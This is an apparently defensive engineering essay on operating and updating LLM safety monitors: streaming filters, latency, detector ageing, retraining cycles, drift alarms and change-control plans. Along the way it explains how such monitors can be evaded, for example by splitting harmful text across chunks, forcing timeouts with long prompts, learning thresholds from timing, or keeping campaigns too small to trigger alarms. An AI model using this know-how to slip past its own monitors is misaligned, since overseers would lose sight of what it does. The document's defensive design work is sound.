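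Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes two ways to filter a reply while the model is still writing it. By default, the service collects a chunk of text, runs the filter on it, and releases it if it passes. In asynchronous mode, the service sends each token to the user immediately and runs the filter alongside. The filter adds no delay, but the user may see harmful text before the filter catches it. Microsoft promises a signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, or roughly 150 to 200 English words.

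In Microsoft's example, a user asks for the lyrics to "Hey Jude". The service stops when the filter detects copyrighted text somewhere between characters 65 and 1,056, and by then the user could have received nearly all of that passage. The application can remove the text from the screen, but the user may already have read or copied it.

Microsoft recommends the default mode for uses such as customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and the asynchronous mode for internal programming tools and creative writing. An older version of Microsoft's *Content filtering* described the asynchronous mode as a preview for approved customers. The mode is now open to everyone, and the promise of about 1,000 characters hasn't changed. Amazon's cloud service offers the same choice. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* says the default mode, which holds text back until a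 scan finishes, adds some delay but gives "better accuracy".

Chunk size can affect the verdict as well as the delay. Small chunks reach the user sooner, but a filter that reads each chunk separately can miss a harmful passage split between two of them. tianpan.co recommends including some of the previous chunk in each check.

Checking afterwards is much less suitable for agents, because an application can hide a paragraph but can't always reverse a payment. Pal and colleagues rule it out for Uber's agents. The guard must approve a request before the agent starts and a response before the user sees it.

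### Designs that meet both requirements

A chat service that only writes text can start the main model and the input check at the same time and hold back the reply until the verdict arrives. The check adds no delay if it finishes before the first words are ready. The operator wastes some computing on blocked replies, but very little if the check flags less than 1% of traffic. This approach doesn't work if the main model can take actions before the verdict arrives.

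It also helps to choose a monitor that does about the same amount of work every time. A monitor that writes out its reasoning takes longer when it has more to write, and one different token can change the rest of its reasoning. *RealGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that reasons in its internal states. Its 8-billion-parameter version took 57 milliseconds per decision, compared with 792 for GuardReasoner, an earlier monitor of the same size. It also classified requests slightly better, scoring 82.8 against 81.0 on a measure that combines precision and recall.

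Gujarati and colleagues applied the idea of fixed work to a whole service in Clockwork, a research system they built in 2020. They ran an image classifier 11 million times on an otherwise idle GPU and found that 99.99% of runs took within 0.03% of the median time. The model performs the same operations for every image, so most of the delays in a real service come from the software around it. For example, running several requests at once on the same GPU raised output by up to 25% but made the slowest requests 100 times slower, because the chip's own scheduling determined how they shared its resources.

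Clockwork moves these decisions from the individual machines to a central controller, which records how long each model takes at each batch size and schedules what every GPU runs and when. Each GPU runs one batch at a time. If the controller calculates that a request can't finish by its deadline, it cancels it before it starts. Clockwork met a 100-millisecond limit for 99.9999% of requests.

Even so, predictable timing doesn't guarantee consistent verdicts. Clockwork prepares separate routines for batches of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and chooses between them based on the queue and the deadlines. If those routines add numbers in different orders, a request's score can depend on how busy the service is. And if Clockwork cancelled a request from a safety monitor, the monitor would get no verdict, so the operator would still have to choose between failing open and failing closed.

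An operator could get both properties by using a single shape for all the work, as CoRun does with its fixed batches for text generation. For a monitor that scores text, this might work as follows:

1. Cut each prompt into windows of 512 tokens, starting a new one every 256 tokens so that they overlap, and fill any empty space with padding.
2. Process exactly 16 windows at a time, adding dummy windows if there aren't enough.
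3. Use the highest window score as the score for the prompt.

Every pass then does the same amount of work in the same order. A prompt of 10,000 tokens makes 39 windows and needs three passes. If a pass takes 20 milliseconds, the service can calculate in advance that this prompt will take 60 milliseconds, plus any time in the queue. It can set the timeout to match, so an attacker can't cause a timeout just by adding text.

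The padding wastes compute when traffic is light, and the monitor could miss an attack whose parts are more than 512 tokens apart. Long prompts are also more likely to be wrongly flagged because they contain more windows. If each window had an independent 1% chance of a wrong flag, a harmless prompt with 39 windows would have a 32% chance of being flagged. Engineers therefore have to set the threshold using whole prompts of realistic lengths, not single windows.

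If the operator keeps variable batches and rechecks scores near the threshold, the rechecks lengthen the slowest response times. Suppose an ordinary check takes 40 milliseconds and a recheck takes another 60. If 2% of prompts need a recheck, the 99th percentile is at least 100 milliseconds, however fast the other 98% are. A timeout of 80 milliseconds would cut off every recheck, and the service would have to allow or block all the borderline prompts by default. The extra delay could also reveal to an attacker that a prompt had scored close to the threshold, unless the service held every verdict for 100 milliseconds.

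## When a frozen monitor should be changed

A monitor can return consistent verdicts on time and still catch fewer attacks each month, because people keep inventing new ones. Freezing its weights protects users from unexpected changes in its behavior, but the operator eventually has to change the weights.

### How a fixed detector ages

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and did not update it afterwards. Over the next nine months its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%, although it would have given any particular prompt the same verdict in December as in March.

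Piet and colleagues reconstructed most of the jailbreak data in this test by sampling jailbreaks according to how many votes each had on a website where people shared them. They also assumed that attackers were not trying to evade the detector. Attackers who test their prompts against a monitor would probably make it less effective faster.

An ageing monitor can also flag many harmless prompts. Sangfor used role-play prompts to test the guard model it had released in March 2026. The model caught 97.38% of the harmful prompts but also flagged 66.87% of the harmless ones. After an update, it caught 97.70% of the harmful prompts and flagged 1.71% of the harmless ones.

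### What an update puts at risk

Medicine has the same dilemma. In *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024) note that a locked algorithm may gradually go out of date, while one that keeps learning may take in a harmful update. Such an update could make a safety monitor miss attacks it used to catch.

An update also makes earlier evidence less relevant. As Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, engineers who fully retrain a guard have to revalidate every decision boundary they had already checked. They can rerun stored tests quickly, but evidence from live service takes time to replace. Suppose staff confirm and label 100 independent live attacks a day. To be 95% confident that a monitor misses fewer than 0.1% of such attacks, they need about 3,000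 without a miss, which takes 30 days. If the company releases a new version every week, it replaces each one before collecting that much evidence.

Evidence about a frozen monitor also goes out of date. Piet and colleagues first measured a miss rate of 0.2%, but by the end of the year the rate was more than 25 times as high. An operator can measure how fast this happens by testing the frozen monitor on newly collected attacks every month. If the monitor still catches them, the old evidence is still valid and there is little reason to retrain. If it doesn't, the old evidence has already lost much of its value, so less is lost by updating the monitor.

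### Sangfor's update cycle

Sangfor has updated its guard model mainly through an automated system since April 2026. Ming and colleagues describe a round of updating as follows:

1. Security staff confirm a new threat and describe it, with at least 30 examples. They learn about threats from customers, from their own attack exercises, and from software that groups unfamiliar live conversations.
2. Language models write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. Some of the harmless ones are deliberately close to the harmful ones, such as advice against gambling alongside advice on how to bet.
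3. Software checks the labels and runs each example through the deployed guard eight times. It keeps every example that the guard gets wrong or is unsure about, but only some of the easy ones.
4. Software trains a new guard and tests it on the new threat and on earlier ones.

The test uses F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

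On a scale of 0 to 100, a guard scores well only if both are high. The result determines what happens next:

| Test result | Next step |
|---|---|
| F1 below 90 on the new threat | write new training data |
| F1 of at least 95 on the new threat, and no earlier threat down by more than 5 points | deploy |
| anything else | train further with a reward that penalizes misses more than wrong flags, then test again |

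If new training data doesn't solve the problem either, a person takes over.

Each round starts from the original base model, Qwen3 1.7B, and trains on the examples kept from every round so far. According to Ming and colleagues, the old examples help the guard keep its earlier skills, and engineers can discard a bad round without any trace of it remaining in later versions. (An equation in their overview contradicts this description by starting training from the deployed guard instead of the base model.) The disadvantage is that each fresh training run causes churn.

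A round takes about 16 hours, including 2 hours of staff time, or 24 hours if the guard needs the extra training. Sangfor's staff used to need 40 to 90 hours per threat and could handle three or four threats a month. From April to June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception involved a language in which the models used to write the training data are weak.

### What Sangfor measured about older threats

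Ming and colleagues followed six of the threats through six rounds. At the end, the guard's F1 on each of the first five was within 0.6 points of its F1 just after training on that threat. They also ran six public safety benchmarks after every round. Five scores were higher at the end than at the start, and the sixth fell from 77.00 to 76.76.

That sixth benchmark had fallen from 77.75 to 73.76 in one round, and Sangfor's rule would not have stopped a larger fall because it covers only the earlier threats. The rule also compares each candidate with the version it would replace, not with a fixed standard. A guard could therefore lose 5 points on an old threat in every round and still pass each time, falling from 98 to 73 in five rounds. This didn't happen in the six rounds.

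Ming and colleagues give good evidence that a guard can learn quickly without forgetting old threats. But they don't report how many individual verdicts changed between versions, or how often each version wrongly flagged ordinary live traffic, so a customer can't tell from their results whether a harmless prompt that passed in April would still pass in June.

### Changing the outer layer

An operator can also keep the weights fixed and change another part of the system. The smallest such change is moving the threshold, but that doesn't help if a new kind of attack scores lower than most harmless prompts.

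*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) adds a correction layer to a guard model. Two small probes read the model's internal states and estimate the chance that its verdict is wrong under the operator's policy. One probe checks "safe" verdicts for missed harmful content, and the other checks "unsafe" verdicts for harmless content blocked by mistake. If a verdict is more likely wrong than right, the layer reverses it.

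They tested the layer on three guard models and two data sets, using a language model's reading of the policy as the correct answer. Agreement with that reading rose in all six combinations of guard and data set, and the layer caught 29% to 81% of the unsafe items that the guards had passed. In three combinations it also increased wrong flags, in the worst case from 1.8% to 8.8% of harmless items. A layer that reverses this many verdicts needs the same versioning and testing as new weights.

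Sandoval and Topcu also simulated 100 episodes in which a new category of harm entered the traffic. In each, the system collected up to 1,200 labels to refit the layer. It accepted the new layer if recall was no more than 5 percentage points lower than before the episode and the false-positive rate no more than 5 points higher. The system accepted a new layer in 79 episodes, using a median of 600 labels, but the new layer had better recall than the one it replaced in only 44 of them. Each test used only 300 labelled items, so recall had a standard error of 3 to 7 points, about as large as the permitted drop in recall.

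The other 21 episodes would have required fine-tuning the guard itself, which Sandoval and Topcu tried once. Fine-tuning alone exceeded the limit on wrong flags in four of five runs. With a refitted layer on top, all five runs met both limits on the same large test set.

Mo and colleagues propose adding a new specialist model for each new group of threats. A router selects which specialists check each conversation. The old specialists stay frozen, and engineers retrain only the router. In their tests, this preserved detection of older threats better than repeatedly fine-tuning a single guard. But old verdicts can still change, because a frozen specialist can't flag an attack that the retrained router no longer sends to it.

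An outer layer can also stop working without producing an error. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested a layer that withholds judgement when a classifier's confidence falls below a threshold set using old labelled examples. When traffic changes, the layer is supposed to give more weight to the old examples that most resemble the new traffic. With three of the four classifiers, the software separated old from new traffic so easily that it gave every old example the same minimum weight, so the adjustment did almost nothing.

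Leong fixed this for two classifiers, on one kind of new traffic, by compressing their internal states to 32 numbers before comparing them. For Llama Guard 3, the layer's answer then included the correct label in 88.5% of cases, up from 55.5% and close to the 90% target. But an answer can include both labels, which counts as withholding judgement. Leong didn't measure how often that happened, so some of the improvement may come from the layer making fewer decisions.

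### Why traffic alarms miss small campaigns

Some systems adapt only after an alarm. Leong's alarm compares a monitor's most recent 100 or 200 scores with a stored sample of normal ones. For each possible score, it calculates the share of each group at or below that score. It goes off if the largest difference between the two shares, D, exceeds a limit. The alarm went off in all 800 simulated runs, but in 106 of them it went off before the traffic had changed or on a comparison stream that never changed.

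The test was easy in one respect, because every prompt after the change came from the new source, and most of them were attacks. In live traffic, attacks are mixed with far more harmless prompts. If a new attack makes up a share m of the traffic, the share of all scores at or below s is

(1 − m) × F(s) + m × G(s),

where F(s) is the share for normal traffic and G(s) is the share for the attack. This differs from F(s) by m × (G(s) − F(s)), which can never be more than m. In one of Leong's set-ups the limit on D was 0.292, so apart from random variation, an attack would have to make up at least 29% of traffic to trigger the alarm.

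In the hypothetical service, attacks are only 0.01% of traffic. Detecting a change that small with this method would take nearly 200 million prompts, or more than two weeks of traffic, even if harmless traffic stayed the same. Harmless traffic would change, though, and its ordinary variety already causes false alarms. When Leong replaced the uniform harmless prompts with a mixture that included creative writing and code, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the limit on the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%.

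Sandoval and Topcu's alarm checks for verdicts that are probably wrong, which makes it more sensitive. It detected all 100 simulated campaigns, but by then the new material typically made up 11.5% of traffic, which would be 1.3 million prompts a day in the invented service.

An operator who waits for alarms like these will miss most small campaigns. Customer reports and regular tests with new attacks are better reasons to update. Sangfor's results also support keeping people involved. Ming and colleagues compared their system with AdaptiveGuard, which updates itself when prompts look unusual. AdaptiveGuard never reacted to two of the six threats because the harmful prompts looked like ordinary text.

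### Verdicts that become training data

A monitor affects the data that engineers later use to judge and retrain it. Feng and colleagues describe this problem in hospitals. If an algorithm warns that a patient is at risk of septic shock, doctors may give antibiotics and prevent it, and the warning then looks like a mistake. Checking only untreated patients doesn't solve this, because most of them were already low-risk. Similarly, when a monitor blocks a prompt, the main model never answers it, so nobody finds out whether the answer would have been harmful.

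The effect is strongest when a monitor trains on its own labels. Suppose a new attack appears in 1,000 prompts a week and the monitor catches 300 of them. The next training set contains 300 of these prompts labelled harmful and 700 labelled harmless, which trains the monitor to allow the attack. If it had caught 950, the same procedure would have made it better at catching the attack.

Retraining on the detector's own labels may have worked so well for Piet and colleagues because the jailbreaks in their data changed slowly, so the detector already recognized most new ones. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the fixed detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks, and one retrained weekly on its own labels caught 99.7%, the same as with human labels. They warn that retraining on the detector's own labels would fail against a completely new kind of attack.

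They therefore built a second check that doesn't use the detector's labels. When a prompt gets a harmful answer, software replaces the harmful question in the prompt with ten others and tests whether the main model answers those too. At a false-positive rate of 1%, this check missed 4.1% of jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, while the retrained detector missed 0.2% of jailbreaks. But the check found some new kinds of attack that the detector had missed, so it could be useful for alerting analysts.

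Feedback can also weaken alarms. After each successful repair, Sandoval and Topcu's system added the new attack to its record of normal traffic. Two of their five series of campaigns ended when a later campaign failed to set off the alarm. Without an alarm, the system collected no labels, so nobody could tell whether those campaigns had done any harm.

To reduce these effects, an operator can have people label a random sample of prompts without seeing the monitor's verdicts. For blocked prompts, the main model can write an answer on an isolated machine so that reviewers can judge it. Because missed attacks are rare, it makes sense to sample more heavily just below the threshold and weight the results to correct for this. If reviewers read one in 10 prompts from that range and one in 10,000 from the rest, each attack they find counts as 10 or 10,000 in the estimated total.

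### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorize future changes to a medical device in advance. A manufacturer submits a plan for the changes along with its application to sell the device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Congress gave this process a legal basis on December 29, 2022, according to the FDA's draft guidance *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024).

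The FDA's current guidance on medical devices that use AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). It recommends that manufacturers describe their planned changes, explain how they will develop, test and release them, and assess the effects. According to the December 2024 version, these are recommendations, and manufacturers may meet the legal requirements in other ways. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) write in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the 2025 text also explains which changes still need a new application.

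The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a comparable rule in Article 43. After a substantial modification, the provider of a high-risk AI system must repeat its conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before authorizing it, but for most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so a regulator may not see the plan in advance.

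Neither rule normally covers a safety monitor for a chat service. US law defines a medical device largely by its purpose, such as diagnosing or treating disease. The EU's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, education and law enforcement, but not filtering a chatbot's conversations. A monitor built into a medical device or a hiring system would probably come under the rules for that product. The EU Act also requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to reduce systemic risks, which they may do partly with monitors, but it has no procedure for approving a monitor's updates in advance. Most operators would therefore have such a plan only if they chose to adopt one.

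### A change plan for one monitor

Suppose the invented chat service uses a guard model that flags 0.05% of harmless prompts and catches 90% of a collection of 3,000 prepared attacks. The company could permit these changes in advance:

| Change | Evidence needed | Fastest full release | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a rule that blocks one confirmed attack | catches 29 of 30 reserved variants and newly flags at most 0.01% of harmless prompts | 1 hour | two on-call engineers |
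| Move the threshold | false-positive rate stays between 0.04% and 0.06%, and at most 1% of the prepared attacks are newly missed | 4 hours | two on-call engineers |
| Refit a correction layer | the same limits, no changed verdicts on the protected set, and a day's shadow run | 2 days | a separate evaluation team |
| Retrain the weights | all of the above, plus a test on attacks that the training team hasn't seen, and a canary | 5 days | a separate evaluation team |
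| Anything else, such as a new policy | a new plan | no fixed time | the head of safety |

To measure the false-positive rate, engineers run the candidate on a million recent prompts. People have to read only the 600 or so that it flags. About 500 of these are harmless, which is enough to measure the rate to within about a tenth of its value.

The guard's weights stay frozen unless staff confirm a new kind of attack or the guard catches fewer than 85% of the new attacks in its monthly test. Each candidate replacement must meet the limits when compared with the current version. It may also newly miss no more than 2% of the prepared attacks compared with the version in service when the company approved the plan. This second comparison prevents the slow decline that Sangfor's rule would allow. Blocking rules expire after 14 days unless somebody renews them, so temporary fixes don't accumulate.

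Suppose a customer reports a new attack on Monday morning. Two engineers add a blocking rule within the hour, which gives the training team time to retrain the guard. If training is as fast as Sangfor's, the retrained guard is ready on Tuesday. The shadow run is on Wednesday, the canary starts on Thursday, and the new version reaches everyone on Saturday.

On Sunday, programmers at a company that has just joined the service complain that it refuses their questions about old security breaches. Any on-call engineer can go back to the previous guard immediately, without asking the team that trained the new one. Monday's blocking rule stays in place, so the new attack remains blocked. The previous guard and the rule ran together for most of the week, so the engineer isn't deploying an untested combination. Bringing back the retrained guard requires the evaluation team's approval.
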